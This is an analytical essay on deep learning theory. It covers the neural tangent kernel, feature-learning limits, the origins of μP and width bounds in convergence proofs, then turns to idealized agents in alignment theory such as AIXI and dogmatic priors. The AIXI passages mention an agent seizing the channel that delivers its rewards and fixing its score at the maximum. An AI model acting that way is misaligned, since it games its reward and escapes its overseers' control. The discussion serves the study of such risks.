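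The result for kernels taken from partly trained networks qualifies what Fort and colleagues found. Such a kernel may match the finished network on one data set, but matching it as the amount of data grows is harder. Vyas and co-authors still called the NTK a good starting point. They objected that it mispredicts how error depends on the amount of data, which a theory of generalization ought to predict correctly.

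### What researchers gave up and what they kept

Researchers' own statements are the best evidence that opinion changed. In 2019, Chizat and colleagues thought lazy training was unlikely to explain the success of networks on difficult tasks, while Lee and colleagues thought many realistic networks might be lazy. By 2026, Simon and colleagues, including Jacot, had written that the kernel limit "is not the right one to study". They also said it was widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features, which the kernel limit had seemed to rule out.

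Researchers kept working on the NTK even as they became less confident that the kernel regime explains how practical networks learn. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) still ranks the NTK among the most successful tools for analysing training and generalization, and credits it with reviving research on kernel regression.

For linearized models with a fixed kernel, the exact formulas for the course of training and the final predictions still hold at any width, and the theorem that sufficiently wide networks approach them is not in doubt. But finite networks can be far from the limit. Guillen and colleagues cite studies by Wenger and co-authors (2024) and Liu and co-authors (2025) that found considerable deviations from the infinite-width predictions.

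The neural tangent kernel has been somewhat more successful at explaining optimization than generalization, though perhaps by less than people sometimes suggest. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a theorem about lazy training may explain why wide networks converge without explaining feature learning. That is right for networks that satisfy the theorem's assumptions. But in Fort and colleagues' ResNet20, the kernel changed substantially while the network was fitting its data, so a proof that relies on a nearly constant kernel does not explain why that network reached a low training error.

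The kernel regime may still describe fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained model to a new task. Evidence from language models tends to support this, and Chizat and colleagues' formula suggests why. A pretrained model often starts near the right answers, which makes $\|f_0 - y\|$ small and so keeps $\kappa$ small. But the relevant kernel is then the one the model acquired in pretraining. The 2018 theorem is about the kernel of a random network, so it cannot explain where the pretrained model's features came from.

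## Judging a limit as a step toward better theory

A theory can describe the world badly and still lead people to a better one. Bohr's model is wrong about how electrons move, yet physicists reached quantum mechanics partly by working on it. People defend the neural tangent kernel in the same way, as a stepping stone, against the worry that it was the wrong limit to study and theorists wasted years on it. But almost any earlier work looks like a step once something good has followed it, which weakens this defence.

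### The charge against the kernel limit

Yang and Hu called the lack of feature learning a "fatal weakness" of the NTK as a model of practical networks. Their objection is that people wanted to understand how networks learn useful representations of their data, and the kernel limit removes that process. Inaccuracy at finite size would be acceptable on its own, since every limit has it.

Pretraining shows how much the kernel limit leaves out. Yang and Hu proved that pretraining is useless in this limit, even if the whole network is then fine-tuned along with a new output layer. They also tested a case the theorem doesn't cover, in which the network keeps its old output layer. The task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. After training on many similar problems, a model saw one example each of five unfamiliar characters and had to classify new drawings of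 them. Guessing would get 20% right. The kernel limit of a ReLU network got 47.8%, while the feature-learning limit of a linear network got 66.4% and a linear network with only eight hidden neurons got 64.5%.

Theorists also had an alternative to the kernel limit. Yang and Hu's references date three of the papers on the mean-field limit, which keeps feature learning, to May 2018, and Jacot and colleagues' paper on the kernel limit to June. By these dates, the feature-learning limit came first for two-layer networks, although Simon and colleagues describe it as an answer to the kernel limit.

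This part of the charge is somewhat overstated, though. The mean-field papers of 2018 covered only two-layer networks. Versions for deeper networks began to appear in 2019, but Yang and Hu point out that these versions did not allow the usual random starting weights, and that under some of them the function the network computes never changed during training.

Feature-learning limits are also hard to compute. With a polynomial activation function, the exact calculation involves polynomials whose degree roughly doubles at every training step, reaching about a million after 20 steps. Yang and Hu therefore used linear networks with one hidden layer for their realistic tasks. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, had computed kernels for 21-layer image networks. A theorist in 2019 who wanted exact predictions for a deep nonlinear network had few options besides the kernel limit.

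### What the defence has to show

To call the NTK a step toward better theory, one has to show that later researchers used it, that they would have struggled to get their results without it, and that the effort was in proportion to those results.

Published papers mostly let us tell whether later theorists used a limit, because papers contain citations, proofs and stated motives. They give only hints about what would have happened without the limit, such as how long earlier attempts failed or whether several groups found the same thing independently. We can hardly tell from them whether the benefit was in proportion to the effort, because nobody has counted the hours that went into the NTK or knows what the same people would have done instead.

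### Two regimes from two limits

The first argument for the NTK is that it revealed the contrast between kernel training and feature learning. Simon and colleagues call this contrast a central finding of infinite-width theory. They compare it to the way a material springs back after a small force but changes its internal structure under a large one.

Theorists needed both the kernel limit and the mean-field limit to see the contrast between them. Chizat and colleagues described lazy training in December 2018, only six months after the NTK paper. Yang and Hu also cite a 2019 paper by Mei and co-authors, who had helped develop the mean-field limit. That paper showed that the kernel limit describes the mean-field limit's behaviour over short times.

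The kernel limit showed that a network with ordinary scaling stops learning features as it widens. The mean-field papers could not have shown this by themselves, since they established only that a very wide network can learn features. Yang and Hu proved that the default scaling in common software also leads to a kernel limit when the learning rate is small enough to keep training stable, which is useful to know because so many people rely on that default.

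This claim holds up well, but it justifies only the early work. Theorists understood the contrast in two-layer networks by the end of 2018, so that contrast can't be the reason for kernel papers that came years later.

### The ancestry of μP

The maximal update parameterization (μP) is the most practical result credited to this research. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, discussed its origins in two posts in April 2026. The first, *Quick Paper Review*, is a sceptical review of Simon and colleagues' survey. The second, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, traces μP to two lines of research that were both called mean-field theory. One is the two-layer training limit, and the other is the study of signal propagation, which a team at Google Brain pursued from 2016.

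Signal propagation concerns deep networks before training. Suppose that a ReLU network's middle-layer weights have variance $s/n$, and that the total input to each neuron in some layer has variance $q$. In a wide network these totals are Gaussian. The ReLU sets half of them to zero, so the average squared output is $q/2$, and the totals in the next layer have variance

$$q' = \frac{s\,q}{2}.$$

With $s = 2$ the signal keeps its size. After ten layers, it shrinks to about a thousandth of its size with $s = 1$ and grows 58-fold with $s = 3$. Engineers can use a calculation like this to choose starting weights, but it doesn't describe what happens once training changes them.

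Yang's papers support Chan's account. μP came out of Tensor Programs, a method for computing the infinite-width limit of almost any calculation a network performs. Yang and Hu say that the first version of Tensor Programs, from February 2019, mainly served to extend the Gaussian process and NTK limits to arbitrary architectures and to make the signal-propagation results rigorous. They cite thirteen works on signal propagation. Yang co-wrote five of them, including four with Samuel Schoenholz, a pioneer of the field. μP is linked just as clearly to the other line of work, because it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling in a network with one hidden layer.

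The NTK is also part of μP's history. One of the three papers that laid the foundations for μP derives the NTK for any architecture. Yang and Hu describe the Gaussian process as the limit of a network's first forward pass and the NTK as the limit of its first backward pass, and they obtain μP's limit by applying the same recipe to all of training. They say they looked for other limits because the NTK limit lacks feature learning.

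Later researchers therefore used the NTK as a test case for their method and as a problem to solve, but they did not need it as a premise. The general theorem behind Tensor Programs does not depend on kernel research. Researchers also did not need years of work on kernels to see how to move beyond the NTK. Yang and Hu say it was clear by April 2019 that the method could compute feature-learning limits, and that the paper was delayed while the foundations were rewritten in a more readable form.

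It is harder to say whether μP would have been difficult to find without the NTK. The main mathematical obstacle appears after the first training step. A middle layer's weight matrix $W$ carries signals forward, and its transpose $W^\top$ carries errors back. Before training, theorists can treat the two as independent. But one gradient step adds a multiple of $W^\top z$ to the layer's input, where $z$ is the error signal, so the next forward pass has to compute $WW^\top z$ (for a network without the nonlinear function). Its $i$-th entry is

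$$z_i \sum_j W_{ij}^2 \;+\; \sum_j \sum_{k \neq i} W_{ij}W_{kj}\,z_k.$$

The first sum has $n$ terms that average $1/n$, so it tends to 1 and leaves an exact copy of $z_i$. The rest behaves like Gaussian noise. If the matrices were independent, the copy of $z_i$ would vanish. Anyone who applied the signal-propagation formulas to training would therefore miss it. Tensor Programs tracks such terms automatically.

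The deep mean-field papers had avoided this problem by choosing different starting weights. Yang and Hu remark that a random matrix in the middle of a μP network behaves more like one in a Gaussian process or NTK calculation than like those in the mean-field papers. This is the best evidence that kernel research supplied something the mean-field approach lacked. But researchers studying signal propagation were already calculating with such matrices in 2016, two years before the NTK.

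In the first post, Chan argued that one can derive scaling rules like μP's by experiment or from a simple toy model. He is right about the toy model, since the two-layer linear example in *Tensor Programs V* uses little more than the law of large numbers. But the right toy model is much easier to find when one already knows the answer. Engineers worked for two decades with the usual rule for the size of starting weights, which dates from 1998, without arriving at μP, but they had little reason to look until models became too expensive to tune directly.

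Simon and colleagues credit both Geiger and co-authors and Yang and Hu with extending the feature-learning limit to networks of any depth. Several groups had found the two-layer version within a few months of one another. Since other groups were this close, somebody would probably have found μP without the NTK, though perhaps later.

### What the kernel results explain by themselves

Some kernel results may be worth having even if they never lead to a better theory. Simon and colleagues credit linearized models with capturing the tendency to learn simple functions first, the way error falls with more data, and double descent.

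Only a small part of our understanding of double descent comes from the NTK. The effect appears in ordinary linear regression, and half of the curve follows from a formula published in 1983. The NTK added a reason to think that linear regression was relevant to neural networks, but that reason applies only to networks near the kernel regime. Similarly, one of the papers that Simon and colleagues cite on how error falls with data in kernel methods dates from 2007, before the NTK was introduced.

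It did more to explain why networks learn simple functions first. Take the two-layer ReLU network from the start, with inputs spread evenly around a circle. The error patterns are then waves, and the limiting kernel gives a wave that goes round the circle $k$ times the eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k = \frac{k^2+3}{\pi^2\,(k^2-1)^2} \qquad \text{for even } k.$$

A wave with ten cycles therefore takes 74 times as long to learn as one with two. For $k = 1$ the eigenvalue is 1/4, and for $k = 3, 5, 7$ and so on it is exactly zero, so the network never learns those waves.

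The zeros also occur at finite width. A ReLU with input $t$ outputs $(t + |t|)/2$, so a network of any width is a linear function plus a function that takes the same value at opposite points of the circle. A wave with three cycles has opposite signs at opposite points, so the network cannot represent it. Adding a constant to each neuron's total, as most real networks do, removes the restriction. Deep linear networks compute only linear functions, so studying them could not have revealed this connection between a network's design and what it learns easily.

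The factor of 74 is less certain than the zeros, because a network that changes its features might learn the faster wave much sooner. Zhao recommends recording what each theory controls, under which assumptions, and what it leaves out. The kernel results do well by that standard as long as people state the assumptions along with the results.

### Attribution and fine-tuning

The tangent kernel is also used for purposes that have little to do with infinite width. One is data attribution, which estimates how much each training example affected a model's output. Kernel regression makes this easy because its prediction is a sum over the training examples. In the two-point example from the start, the prediction for the new input was 2/3. Without the point labelled 0 it would have been 0.8, and without the point labelled 1 it would have been 0.

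Simon and colleagues count a 2023 attribution method by Park and co-authors, which uses the tangent kernel, among the "local theories" that help with one piece of deep learning without explaining the whole. The method uses the kernel at the network's trained weights, which already contains whatever features the network learned, so it doesn't need the 2018 theorem about random networks of infinite width. Gradient-based attribution is also older than the tangent kernel. Koh and Liang applied influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s, to neural networks in 2017.

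Accounts of fine-tuning follow the same pattern. Research on the NTK made the kernel formulas familiar, but people apply them to the kernel a model acquired in pretraining. In both cases, people use the tangent kernel and linearization, which make sense at any width, but no longer take the infinite-width limit.

### Whether the effort was worth it

Simon and colleagues think that theory has started to produce useful results, and μP is one of their main examples. Their reply to the objection that people have tried for decades without success is that deep learning's practical success is recent and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. They admit, though, that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning practice.

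In the first post, Chan called the practical results weak. Chan thought the research had so far mainly produced more research explaining known facts, with scaling rules such as μP as the notable exception. Engineers had told Chan that theories of this kind were not useful for large language models. A commenter answered that the failure of good theory is informative because it suggests that the missing explanation lies in the data. Chan replied that experiments from 2016, in which networks fitted random labels, had already shown that a theory of generalization must take into account what the network is trained to learn.

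That reply works against the general lesson, but the NTK also showed something more specific, which is that networks with default scaling lose feature learning as they widen. The random-label experiments did not show this.

Chan's other comparison, which is harder to answer, is with some far simpler toy models of how a network can store more features than it has neurons. Chan thinks these models have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory. They led to interpretability tools that at least one leading AI company uses in production.

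In the second post, Chan takes back part of this. Chan had thought of μP as one brilliant person's achievement, but now saw it as the product of a research tradition that had built on its own results and made predictions that held up in practice. Chan would now point mathematically minded newcomers towards mean-field theory and Tensor Programs. But Chan still thinks theorists are far from explaining why large networks generalize, why particular architectures work or which features networks learn. In the comments, Chan adds that μP by itself is not relevant to safety.

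It would be a mistake to cite this change of mind in defence of the NTK. Chan gives the credit to signal propagation, mean-field theory and Tensor Programs, and still regards the NTK as beautiful but "definitely not how neural networks learn". (One of the reasons given, that only the last layer's weights change noticeably, is wrong.)

μP has certainly saved people money. In one test in *Tensor Programs V*, researchers tuned a language model with 13 million parameters and copied its settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million. All the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 with the published settings. Copying the settings under the default scaling made training diverge. We can't credit the NTK with a share of such savings without knowing how much it sped up the development of μP,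 and we can't estimate that from the published record.

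## Checking whether a limit was chosen for its provability

The neural tangent kernel attracted so much work partly because theorists could prove things about it. This is an advantage, but it also raises the worry that people studied the kernel limit because it was tractable and then came to treat it as an account of real networks. This kind of mistake is called the streetlight effect, after a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

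*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay that accuses AI safety researchers of choosing problems because they are easy, describes how a whole field can make this mistake without anyone intending to. A researcher who picks a hard problem may correctly realize that they are getting nowhere and give up. Someone who picks an easy problem gets results, so they carry on and funders keep paying them.

Most theorists can end up working on a tractable limit even if none of them thinks it matters more. Suppose that each year, 80% of the theorists working on the limit prove a publishable theorem, but only 20% of those working on a more realistic model do. Those who succeed stay, and the rest choose again by flipping a coin. If 100 theorists start out evenly split, 65 of them work on the limit after one year, and the number eventually settles at 80.

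Peer review could strengthen the drift if reviewers prefer difficult proofs. Assumptions can also become standard through repetition. Once many papers share an assumption, researchers can adopt it without defending it, and they may have to adopt it so that readers can compare their theorems with earlier ones.

### How the convergence proofs work

The convergence proofs of 2018 and 2019 are a good test case because many of them assumed widths that no real network has. They were meant to explain why gradient descent reaches a low training error, even on random labels. Many earlier proofs assumed Gaussian inputs and labels generated by another network of a known form. Du, Póczos and colleagues (2018) dropped both assumptions in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, but needed an enormous width.

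They studied the two-layer ReLU network with the $1/\sqrt{n}$ factor, fixed its output weights at +1 or −1, and trained only the hidden weights. The inputs have length 1, and no two are parallel. Let $u$ be the list of the network's outputs on the $N$ training points, $y$ the list of correct answers, and $H$ the matrix of tangent kernel values between training points. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = H\,(y - u).$$

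Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ in the infinite-width limit, which is positive because no two inputs are parallel. A wide network starts with a smallest eigenvalue close to $\lambda_0$. As long as it stays above $\lambda_0/2$, the error shrinks exponentially:

$$\|y - u(t)\|^2 \le e^{-\lambda_0 t}\,\|y - u(0)\|^2.$$

Each neuron's weights move at a speed proportional to the error, with a factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Since the error shrinks exponentially, the total distance they travel is at most about $N/(\sqrt{n}\,\lambda_0)$. The starting error is about $\sqrt{N}$, and the bound on the speed contributes another factor of $\sqrt{N}$.

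For a ReLU network with fixed output weights, $H$ changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some training input. A neuron whose weights move by at most $R$ can switch only if its total input started within $R$ of zero, which has probability less than $R$. If no neuron moves further than about $\lambda_0/N^2$, so few of them switch that the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above $\lambda_0/2$.

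The argument looks circular, because the eigenvalue stays large if the weights move little, and the weights move little if the eigenvalue stays large. Enough width closes the loop. Suppose some neuron were the first to move as far as $\lambda_0/N^2$. Until then the eigenvalue would have been large, so no neuron could have moved further than $N/(\sqrt{n}\,\lambda_0)$. If that distance is the smaller of the two, we have a contradiction. Up to constants, this requires

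$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{n}\,\lambda_0} < \frac{\lambda_0}{N^2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{N^6}{\lambda_0^4}.$$

If the theorem may fail with probability $\delta$ over the random starting weights, the full requirement is of order $N^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$.

For 1,000 data points, $N^6$ is $10^{18}$ neurons. The eigenvalues of the limiting matrix average 1/2, so $\lambda_0$ is at most 1/2 and the factor $1/\lambda_0^4$ multiplies the width by at least 16. Allowing a 1% chance of failure multiplies it by another million.

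### What the required width measures

The theorem guarantees that training succeeds above this width, but it doesn't imply that training fails below it. Du and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 random points with random labels and found that wider networks converged faster, switched fewer neurons on or off and moved their weights less. These networks were far narrower than $10^{18}$ neurons, so the mechanism in the proof also appears at widths the theorem doesn't cover.

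Much of the excess comes from worst-case steps. The proof bounds the change in $H$ by summing the absolute changes in its $N^2$ entries. But if each entry changes by at most $\epsilon$, no eigenvalue can change by more than $N\epsilon$. This bound and a slightly more careful probability argument lower $N^6$ to $N^4$. Du and colleagues said they used the simplest inequalities to keep the proof clean and expected that the width could be reduced.

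The bound is also sensitive to near-duplicates. If two inputs are one degree apart, $\lambda_0$ is at most 0.0029, which makes the required width almost a billion times larger than it would be with $\lambda_0 = 1/2$. Two nearly identical photographs with the same label shouldn't make training much harder, but the theorem must hold even when their labels differ.

Other researchers soon lowered the requirement. *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems* (2019) lists a result of order $N^4$ by Zhang and co-authors. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) cites one of order $N^2$ by Song and Yang, and proves that about $N^{3/2}$ parameters are enough for a smooth activation function. For deep ReLU networks, the proof in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) requires a width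 of order $N$ with suitably chosen starting weights. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and factors such as $\lambda_0$.

| Result | Requirement | With 1,000 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | N⁶ neurons | 10¹⁸ neurons |
| Zhang and co-authors | N⁴ neurons | 10¹² neurons |
| Song and Yang | N² neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
| *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* | N^(3/2) parameters | 32,000 parameters |
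| *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* | N neurons | 1,000 neurons |

The conditions differ somewhat between rows, but the trillion-fold drop in required width between 2018 and 2021 mostly reflects changes in the proofs, not in how easy ordinary networks are to train. The early results for deep networks were even further from practice. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) lists a 2018 theorem that requires a width of order $N^{26}L^{38}$ for $N$ data points and $L$ layers. With 1,000 data points and ten layers, this is $10^{116}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

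Even the later bounds exclude some ordinary networks. The two-layer network from the start has 785,000 weights, far fewer than $N^{3/2}$, which is about 15 million for its 60,000 training images.

Assumptions about the data can reduce the width much further. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) shows that if the limiting kernel separates two classes with some margin, the width of a two-layer network only has to grow as a power of $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of data points. Going from a thousand data points to a million doubles $\log N$. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) extends this result to deep networks. The margin is different for real and random labels, so these bounds depend on what the network has to learn, unlike a bound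 for arbitrary labels.

These improvements show that the kernel argument doesn't require enormous width. But Ji and Telgarsky's analysis, like many of the others, still relies on the limiting kernel. Even when the width they require is realistic, these analyses don't apply to networks whose kernel changes during training, such as Fort and colleagues' ResNet20.

### The critics and their evidence

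Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, made the harshest version of the charge in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (2023). Hoogland wrote that bounds on approximation, generalization and learning "serve mainly as political benchmarks" instead of providing insight, and that theorists compete to improve bounds that give no information about systems anyone cares about. The post introduced a planned series and mostly lists accusations. Hoogland agreed with a commenter that it didn't give enough evidence.

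The papers on required width give this charge some support. Several print tables that rank earlier results by their exponents, which makes a smaller exponent look like an achievement even when no one could build a network of either width. But theorists also knew about the problem. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) complained that most existing results involved "unrealistically wide neural networks", and tried to reduce the width for that reason.

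Others blame peer review. Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that the conference system "tends to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity". In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) write that when Lipton was early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations. The colleague didn't approve of this, but thought reviewing worked that way.

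Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize theorems that lend authority to a paper without supporting its main claims. Their examples include one of Steinhardt's own theorems and the convergence theorem in the paper that introduced the Adam optimizer. The Adam theorem covered convex losses, although the paper was mainly about non-convex problems, and its proof later turned out to be wrong. Adam became popular anyway because it worked well in practice.

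Nakkiran and Belkin (2022) argue in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning* that rigorous mathematics was the only kind of purely scientific work that the main machine learning conferences properly supported. When they wrote, the most recent NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences had subject areas for theory but none for scientific work without theorems. Nakkiran and Belkin add that reviewers often ask for a "theoretical justification" of purely experimental papers, though they describe the evidence for the overall problem as folklore.

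They also point out that nobody can precisely define natural images or natural language, so nobody can state a formal theorem about them. This seems to me the strongest reason to expect a streetlight effect in deep learning theory, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A theorist who wants a theorem has to replace real data with something definable, such as Gaussian inputs or arbitrary labels, and the replacement may leave out much of what makes real networks work.

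### What data on reviewing can tell us

No published data seem to directly test whether reviewers reward difficult proofs. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that reviewers' overall ratings correlated most strongly with their scores for contribution, followed by soundness. But a reviewer who is impressed by a hard proof may give it a high score for contribution, so these correlations don't show whether difficult proofs raise ratings.

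*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28,358 submissions to ICLR, measuring equation density among other features. It reports that clearer writing was associated with a higher chance of acceptance, which is mild evidence against the idea that reviewers reward obscurity. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) notes that the accepted papers in its data have more content, figures and citations than the rejected ones. None of these features, including equation density, measures the difficulty of a proof.

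Any such preference would also be hard to detect in individual decisions. Konan and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees judged the same papers, and one committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A better test would give each reviewer one of two versions of a paper with the same result, one with a simple proof and the other with a needlessly elaborate proof.

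### Why physicists start with solvable cases

The usual reply is that sciences begin with the cases they can solve. Simon and colleagues cite the hydrogen atom and the harmonic oscillator, a mass pulled back towards its resting point by a force proportional to its displacement. They think researchers can learn from similarly solvable cases in deep learning which mechanisms to look for in realistic networks.

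The harmonic oscillator is easy to solve, but physicists have a better reason to use it. Near a stable resting point, almost any smooth force is approximately proportional to the displacement, because that is the first term of its Taylor expansion. So the same solution describes small vibrations of bridges, molecules and pendulums. Physicists also know how it fails. The oscillator's period doesn't depend on how far it swings, whereas a pendulum of length $\ell$ that swings out to an angle $\theta$ (in radians) has the period

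$$2\pi\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{g}}\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{16} + \dots\right).$$

The oscillator is wrong by 0.2% for a swing of 10 degrees and by about 15% for one of 90 degrees.

A linearized network is a first-order Taylor approximation, like a harmonic oscillator used to model a pendulum. The approximation is justified when the weights move little, so it is a reasonable starting point for fine-tuning. But a network that learns new features from scratch is more like a pendulum on a wide swing, and physicists' having started with the oscillator doesn't show that a first-order approximation is good enough in that case.

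There is also a general argument for looking where the light is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the streetlight, where a search takes five minutes, and an 80% chance that they are in the park, where a search takes ten hours. It makes sense to try the streetlight first. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* objected that much of what it calls streetlighting is correct prioritization of this kind, and the essay allows that the easy problems could be the right ones. It is a mistake to keep searching under the light after the five minutes are up, or to search there at all when one already knows that the keys are in the park.

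### Signs of a useful tractable case

One sign that a tractable case is useful is that people test its predictions where its assumptions fail. Ege Erdil, commenting on Hoogland's post, asked for predictions of new observations, since known facts are easy to explain afterwards. Another commenter replied that the NTK predicted properties of real networks better than Hoogland's preferred approach, singular learning theory. The kernel limit does fairly well by this standard, because researchers compared it with networks that had ordinary widths, large learning rates and weight decay. The early convergence proofs gave researchers less to test, since showing that a width is sufficient for convergence doesn't predict what happens in narrower networks.

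Another check is whether theorists relax their assumptions over time, and which ones. Between 2018 and 2021 they greatly reduced the required width, but many proofs still relied on the weights staying close to their starting values. Relaxing other assumptions while keeping the most important one can make results more realistic in one respect without bringing them closer to explaining how networks learn. Work on the mean-field limit and μP did drop the fixed kernel, but with weaker guarantees or harder calculations.

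Finally, researchers who use a tractable case well also report its failures. Arora and colleagues built the best image kernels of their time and reported that ordinary networks beat them, and Jacot and his coauthors later wrote in their survey that the kernel limit was the wrong one to study. They would have had little reason to publish either if they were only protecting a convenient source of theorems.

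## Alignment arguments that assume optimal or unlimited agents

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Alignment theorists also use idealized limits, but usually of an agent's ability rather than a network's size. They may assume that the agent has unlimited computing power, unlimited time to learn, or an optimal strategy. No real agent has any of these, so we need to know which conclusions still hold without them.

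### Chess before Shannon

The best-known defence of such idealizations is *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It compares the state of alignment theory to that of computer chess in the nineteenth century. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a touring chess machine with a person inside, was a hoax. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while a chess move does not follow necessarily from the move before it.

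In 1950 Claude Shannon described a machine that would play chess perfectly by tracing every legal continuation to the end of the game, then working backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. He estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so no computer could finish the search. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, used shortcuts that approximate this search. Poe had no concept of searching through a tree of moves.

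In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares (2015) later turned this into a test for choosing research problems. Nobody knows what program would make a computer fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, even if the computer were the size of Jupiter. We do know, in principle, how such a computer could maximize a score that comes out of an indestructible box. It would try every possible program as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradict the evidence, and take the actions that the rest predict will score highest. But if the box can be opened, the best plan is probably to open it and fix the score at its maximum. A program that maximizes diamond instead of a score also has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, even after it discovers that atoms are made of smaller things.

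The test is sound in only one direction. Any program that works on an ordinary computer also works on a bigger one, so if nobody can solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can solve it with less. But knowing how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power doesn't mean knowing how to solve it with less. In chess, Deep Blue's victory came 47 years after Shannon's paper.

One commenter on the essay objected that assuming unlimited computing power could direct researchers' attention to the wrong questions. An agent with infinite resources can keep a single, completely detailed model of the world, so its problem is to find the diamonds in that model. A limited agent has to switch between rough and detailed models, so its problem is to keep "diamond" meaning the same thing in all of them. Soares had already answered a similar objection by pointing out that one can always leave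 extra computing power unused. That is true, but it doesn't answer this objection, because the problem an unlimited agent faces may still differ from the one a limited agent faces.

Soares also argued from history. In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems out of ad hoc rules and could have concluded that nothing more principled was possible, but Judea Pearl and others later developed probabilistic graphical models. Another commenter replied that these models had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks had replaced them in most others. The history therefore gives the method only limited support. But Soares and Fallenstein had acknowledged that people might build very capable systems without understanding them. They claimed that nobody could then be confident those systems were safe, and the success of neural networks doesn't refute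 this.

*Unbounded analysis*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, warns that an idealization can remove the difficulty it was meant to clarify. Suppose we want to know how an agent could trust a more capable successor that it designs. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly. But an agent that can do this has to be larger than its successor, so the solution excludes the case we wanted to understand, in which the successor is more capable.

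### AIXI and its prior

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the most fully specified ideal agent. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every environment $\nu$ that a computer program could generate, and predicts what it will perceive, $e$, after actions $a$ by averaging over all of them:

$$\xi(e \mid a) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e \mid a).$$

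Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, discounting rewards in the distant future. No computer can carry out this calculation.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. For an agent that only predicts, this hardly matters, because changing the language changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that no similar bound holds for an agent that acts.

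Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts from any computable policy, however poor. They add an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They choose a language in which this environment has a very short program. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so the agent can never distinguish them from experience.

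Let $\varepsilon$ be the threshold that sets how dogmatic the prior is. The agent believes in the punishing environment with probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, so it expects a reward of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ if it deviates. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 0.0099. If the policy earns 0.02 per step, AIXI will follow it forever, even if any other action would earn 1. In a bit-prediction task, such a prior can keep the agent on a policy that predicts only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than flipping a coin.

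Such languages are hard to exclude as contrived. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but the dogmatic language can imitate the original one with only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which is 7 bits in this example, and nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language. Leike and Hutter conclude that no objective and nontrivial optimality result for AIXI remains. One earlier result was that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, but the same is true of every policy.

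Some guarantees survive. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it actually takes. An agent of this kind also eventually acts optimally in certain simple environments where it can recover from any mistake, provided it becomes ever more patient. Tor Lattimore designed a variant that explores more, and its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whatever the language. But it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent trapped in a pit with no reward counts as optimal.

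Limiting computing power doesn't remove the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited running time and program length, from taking any action.

Soares and Fallenstein warn that agents which score well on a measure of intelligence related to AIXI would probably seize control of the channel that delivers their rewards. This is a reasonable worry about an agent that expects seizing the channel to increase its reward, but it doesn't follow from AIXI's definition alone, because under some priors AIXI would do nothing. AIXI is more useful for stating a problem precisely, and *unbounded analysis* says it was the first agent with a complete specification in which anyone could point out the misalignment.

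### Logical induction and its missing deadlines

AIXI can work out everything that follows from its own hypotheses, but a real reasoner may know exactly what a program does at each step and still not know what it will output. Soares and Fallenstein listed this problem, called logical uncertainty, among those that nobody could yet solve even in principle. Two years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a partial solution.

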